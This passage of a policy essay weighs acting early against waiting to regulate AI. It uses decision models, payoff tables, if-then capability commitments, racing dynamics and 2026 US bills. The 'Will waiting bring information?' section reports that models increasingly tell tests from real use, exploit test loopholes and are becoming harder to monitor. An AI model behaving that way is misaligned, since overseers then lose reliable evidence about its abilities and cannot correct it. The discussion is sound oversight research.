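Suppose that b is 1, d is 3, the two periods count equally, and AI has a 40% chance of being harmful. Full use then has an average value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2 in the first period, so a government that expected to learn nothing would not allow it. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the government withdraws it. If it is harmless, which has a 60% chance, it brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. The average total is −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which is better than the zero from never using AI.

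If the government can withdraw AI, full use is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight given to the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the model give a plus.) In the example, the limit is 50%, compared with 33% if nobody will learn anything.

The next table gives the best amount of use in the first period under different assumptions. When AI cannot be withdrawn, whatever use people have begun must continue. In the table, the laboratory always detects harm by the second period.

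| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, AI can be withdrawn | Learning from use, AI cannot be withdrawn | Laboratory, AI can be withdrawn | Laboratory, AI cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay corresponds to the last column, where people can learn without using the technology and adoption may be permanent. If people can learn only by using it, as in the Hells Canyon example of dependent learning, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic government more careful about a permanent step. But it can lead a mildly pessimistic government to allow some use. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and leave such experiments to future work.

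A model's release can be easy or hard to reverse, depending on how the developer releases it. A developer that offers the model through its own servers can withdraw it fairly easily, at least until customers depend on it, but published weights are hard to recall. So Gans's argument for learning by use supports offering a model through servers much more than publishing its weights.

Learning from use also becomes less attractive as the possible damage grows, because people discover the harm by suffering it. If d were 300 instead of 3, the limit would fall from 50% to about 0.7%. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to use the information.

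A small trial can avoid much of this loss if it reveals enough. Gans assumes that a tenth of full use has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. Suppose instead that it is certain to reveal any harm, and that AI has a 45% chance of being harmful. Starting with a tenth is then worth 0.515 on average, compared with 0.2 for full use at once. Even if the government could never withdraw that tenth, starting small would be worth 0.425. A staged release is therefore a good plan for harms that show up among a few thousand users, such as bad medical advice, but a poor test for harms that depend on scale, such as mass unemployment.

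In the later paper, which discussed the nuclear reactors, Gans compares ways of regulating two competing technologies whose harms also become known through use. Making companies liable for the harm they cause often works better than restricting them in advance, because liable companies have to consider possible harm when they choose what to develop. But liability works less well when the harm is more than a company could pay for. A company worth $100 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected loss of $10 billion, but its own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can lose only what it has.

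### Will waiting bring information?

Both models assume that the absence of reported problems is evidence of safety, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely people were to notice a problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI model has a dangerous fault, and testers find nothing. If the tests would have caught 90% of such faults, the probability of a fault falls to 2.4%. If they would have caught half, it falls to 11%, and if only a tenth, it is still 18%.

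Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss dangerous abilities.

Monitoring models at work is also becoming less reliable. Developers increasingly use AI as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they commonly have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before release and tracked the properties that make monitoring possible. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster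 than the institute had expected.

AI systems may become harder to monitor, which would leave the people overseeing them with worse data next year than they have now, whereas astronomers waiting to see the asteroid 2024 YR4 again could expect better data on a known date. This possible decline is a reason to collect evidence and improve the tools for collecting it immediately, whatever one thinks about new laws.

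Evidence of safety can also go out of date. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers, who work at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, thought this was probably right for the models of July 2026. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, which gives little reassurance about more capable successors.

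In both economic models, the technology is either harmful or not, and people gradually find out which. But real developers keep replacing their AI models. If each new generation had an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden fault, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of the next ten had one, however well earlier generations had behaved.

Waiting to regulate brings evidence about harms that are common and visible. By early 2026, for example, AI companies had found criminals and state-linked groups using their tools in cyberattacks. Waiting brings much less evidence about rare disasters or faults that a model shows only outside tests, and the argument about acting early matters most for these harms.

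### The case for not legislating yet

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) argues in *The Value of Waiting* that governments should often let the law lag behind technology. Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from business investment, the subject of Dixit and Pindyck's book, and applies it to a legislature's option to regulate. A legislature that uses this option too early gives up the chance to write a better law once the real problems are clear. Rinehart adds that waiting would not leave AI unregulated, because American regulators already have powers such as consumer protection and product recall.

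The strength of this argument depends on how long a bad law would last. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that the answer will be known in a year. If the danger is real, a rule adopted now would prevent a net loss of 20 before then. If not, the rule causes a loss of 1 for each year it stays in force. Adopting it has an expected benefit of 2 and an expected loss of 0.9 a year. These are equal at just over two years, so a rule that expires after one year is worth adopting, but one that would take ten years to repeal is not.

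Rinehart therefore has a good argument against detailed, permanent statutes but a weak one against temporary rules. Rinehart also considers only the flexibility that a government loses by passing a law, though a government that waits can lose flexibility too if a company publishes dangerous weights in the meantime. Rinehart argues that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", but detection helps only if there is still time to respond. At Armero, an hour or more of warning saved few people because nobody could pass it on.

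Option value can also count against deregulation. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress would probably have been slow to reverse it or to put federal rules in its place. They want Congress to override state laws only after deciding what should replace them.

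### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if they have to. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this strategy:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, within ten years.
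2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what their risks and benefits will be.
3. A technology this important to national security will need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions to provide it takes years.

Therefore governments should start building them before they know whether they will be necessary.

In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) puts measures for gathering information first, such as requiring companies to report on their models and protecting employees who raise concerns. The full essay adds outside audits, better security for model weights, government testing and higher pay for technical experts. California, New York and the European Union already require some disclosure from developers. Winter and Bullock call the strategy "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They argue that a measure with a 5% chance of improving the outcome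 of such a large change is worth the money, even if it is otherwise useless.

This is preparation, a third choice besides acting or waiting, like the early work on a spacecraft for the asteroid 2024 YR4. Bullock thinks people who want strict rules should still prefer it to the status quo. The most serious objection is a libertarian one, since Bullock concedes that a libertarian may expect agencies with new powers to imagine problems to use them on.

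Winter and Bullock respond that testing models and protecting whistleblowers are hard to abuse, and they deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. This is a reasonable answer for the measures they list. But their strategy includes no rule for when a government should stop preparing and act. Without one, a well-informed regulator could still wait too long, as Colombian officials did despite having accurate hazard maps.

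### Commitments triggered by measured capabilities

One answer is to decide in advance what evidence will lead to action. Under an if-then commitment, a developer or a government agrees to take a measure once a model reaches a stated level of ability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until strong safeguards are in place. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Russell Alexander asked what evidence would change the plan for swine flu vaccination, and commitments of this kind answer the same question for AI.

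The trigger for building a safeguard has to leave enough time to finish it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year, so it at least tripled. If a dangerous ability tripled every year and the safeguard took a year to build, work would have to start by the time the ability reached a third of the dangerous level. If growth then sped up to ninefold a year, the same trigger would leave only six months.

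In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof that the models had crossed a threshold, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting on such doubt makes sense when a safeguard's drawbacks are much smaller than the harm it is meant to prevent.

It can also be hard to agree on whether a model has reached the trigger. Anthropic's framework includes thresholds for AI that automates research, which could speed up AI development. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed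 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The threshold may also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous edition. Revising a threshold can be sensible, as the Montreal Protocol's revisions were. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is scientifically justified or merely convenient for the company when that company sets the threshold, judges whether its models have reached it, and would have to pay for the safeguards.

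Independent evaluators could help if they have enough access and authority. For the October review, METR's staff relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. For the November review, METR saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Since September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the company, and has no power except what Anthropic could take away. The last objection is the strongest, because a company is least likely to follow a voluntary trigger when doing so would be expensive.

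### Slowing down when rivals do not

Others want to slow or stop the development of more powerful AI. In 2023, a widely signed open letter asked developers to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to agree on rules that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

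The value of a short pause depends on how people use it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, six months without a disaster would lower the probability of a later one from 20% to only 19.6%. If researchers spent those six months running tests that would catch half of all serious dangers, and found none, the probability would fall to 11%. If the dangers appear only when the technology is in use, however, researchers would learn little about them during a pause, though they could still use the time to build safeguards.

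A pause that covers only public release would leave some of the risk in place, because developers can give a model demanding work inside the company long before the public sees it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Waiting also protects people less when others carry on. Suppose that two developers would each gain 8 from going ahead with a powerful new model. Each one that does so adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost both of them 100, an expected loss of 5 each. The table gives the result for developer A, then for developer B:

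| | B waits | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

Each does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both end up with −2 when they could have had 0. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the risk, because each ignores the loss of 5 that its decision causes the other. Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model similarly ignore part of the damage they may do.

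A country that contributes a quarter of the total danger can remove only a quarter of it by stopping alone, so its action threshold for stopping is four times as high. Winter and Bullock use a similar point against strict rules in democracies, since AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They are probably right about research in general, but rivals may depend on the leaders for ideas or stolen weights, in which case they would slow down too if the leaders did. A country needs to estimate how much of the danger would remain under each measure. Better security against theft, for instance, reduces the danger without giving rivals any advantage.

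If one country deploys a technology first, its rivals can also learn from its mistakes, which gives each country a reason to let another take the risk. Waiting protects a country from local harms, such as damage to schooling, but not from harms that cross borders, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered virus.

An agreement could change the developers' choices if each could check whether the other was keeping to it. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the main step towards verifiable commitments about the pace of development. Gyges's doubts about METR matter even more for an agreement between competitors than for a company's promise to itself, because a developer that suspects the other of cheating has a strong reason to go ahead.

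### Laws and proposals in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that settles these questions. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

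The proposals differ in how much they would require before anyone knows more. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it comes closest to building capacity first. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so its success would depend heavily on pre-release tests, which are becoming less reliable. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could also watch for risks during development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time at the recent pace of AI progress.

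Anthropic has also drafted a bill. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a leaked version as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz doubts it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Such a framework could reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals, but only if governments could verify that others were complying. Verification would require the kind of access to companies' models that outside evaluators have only begun to get.
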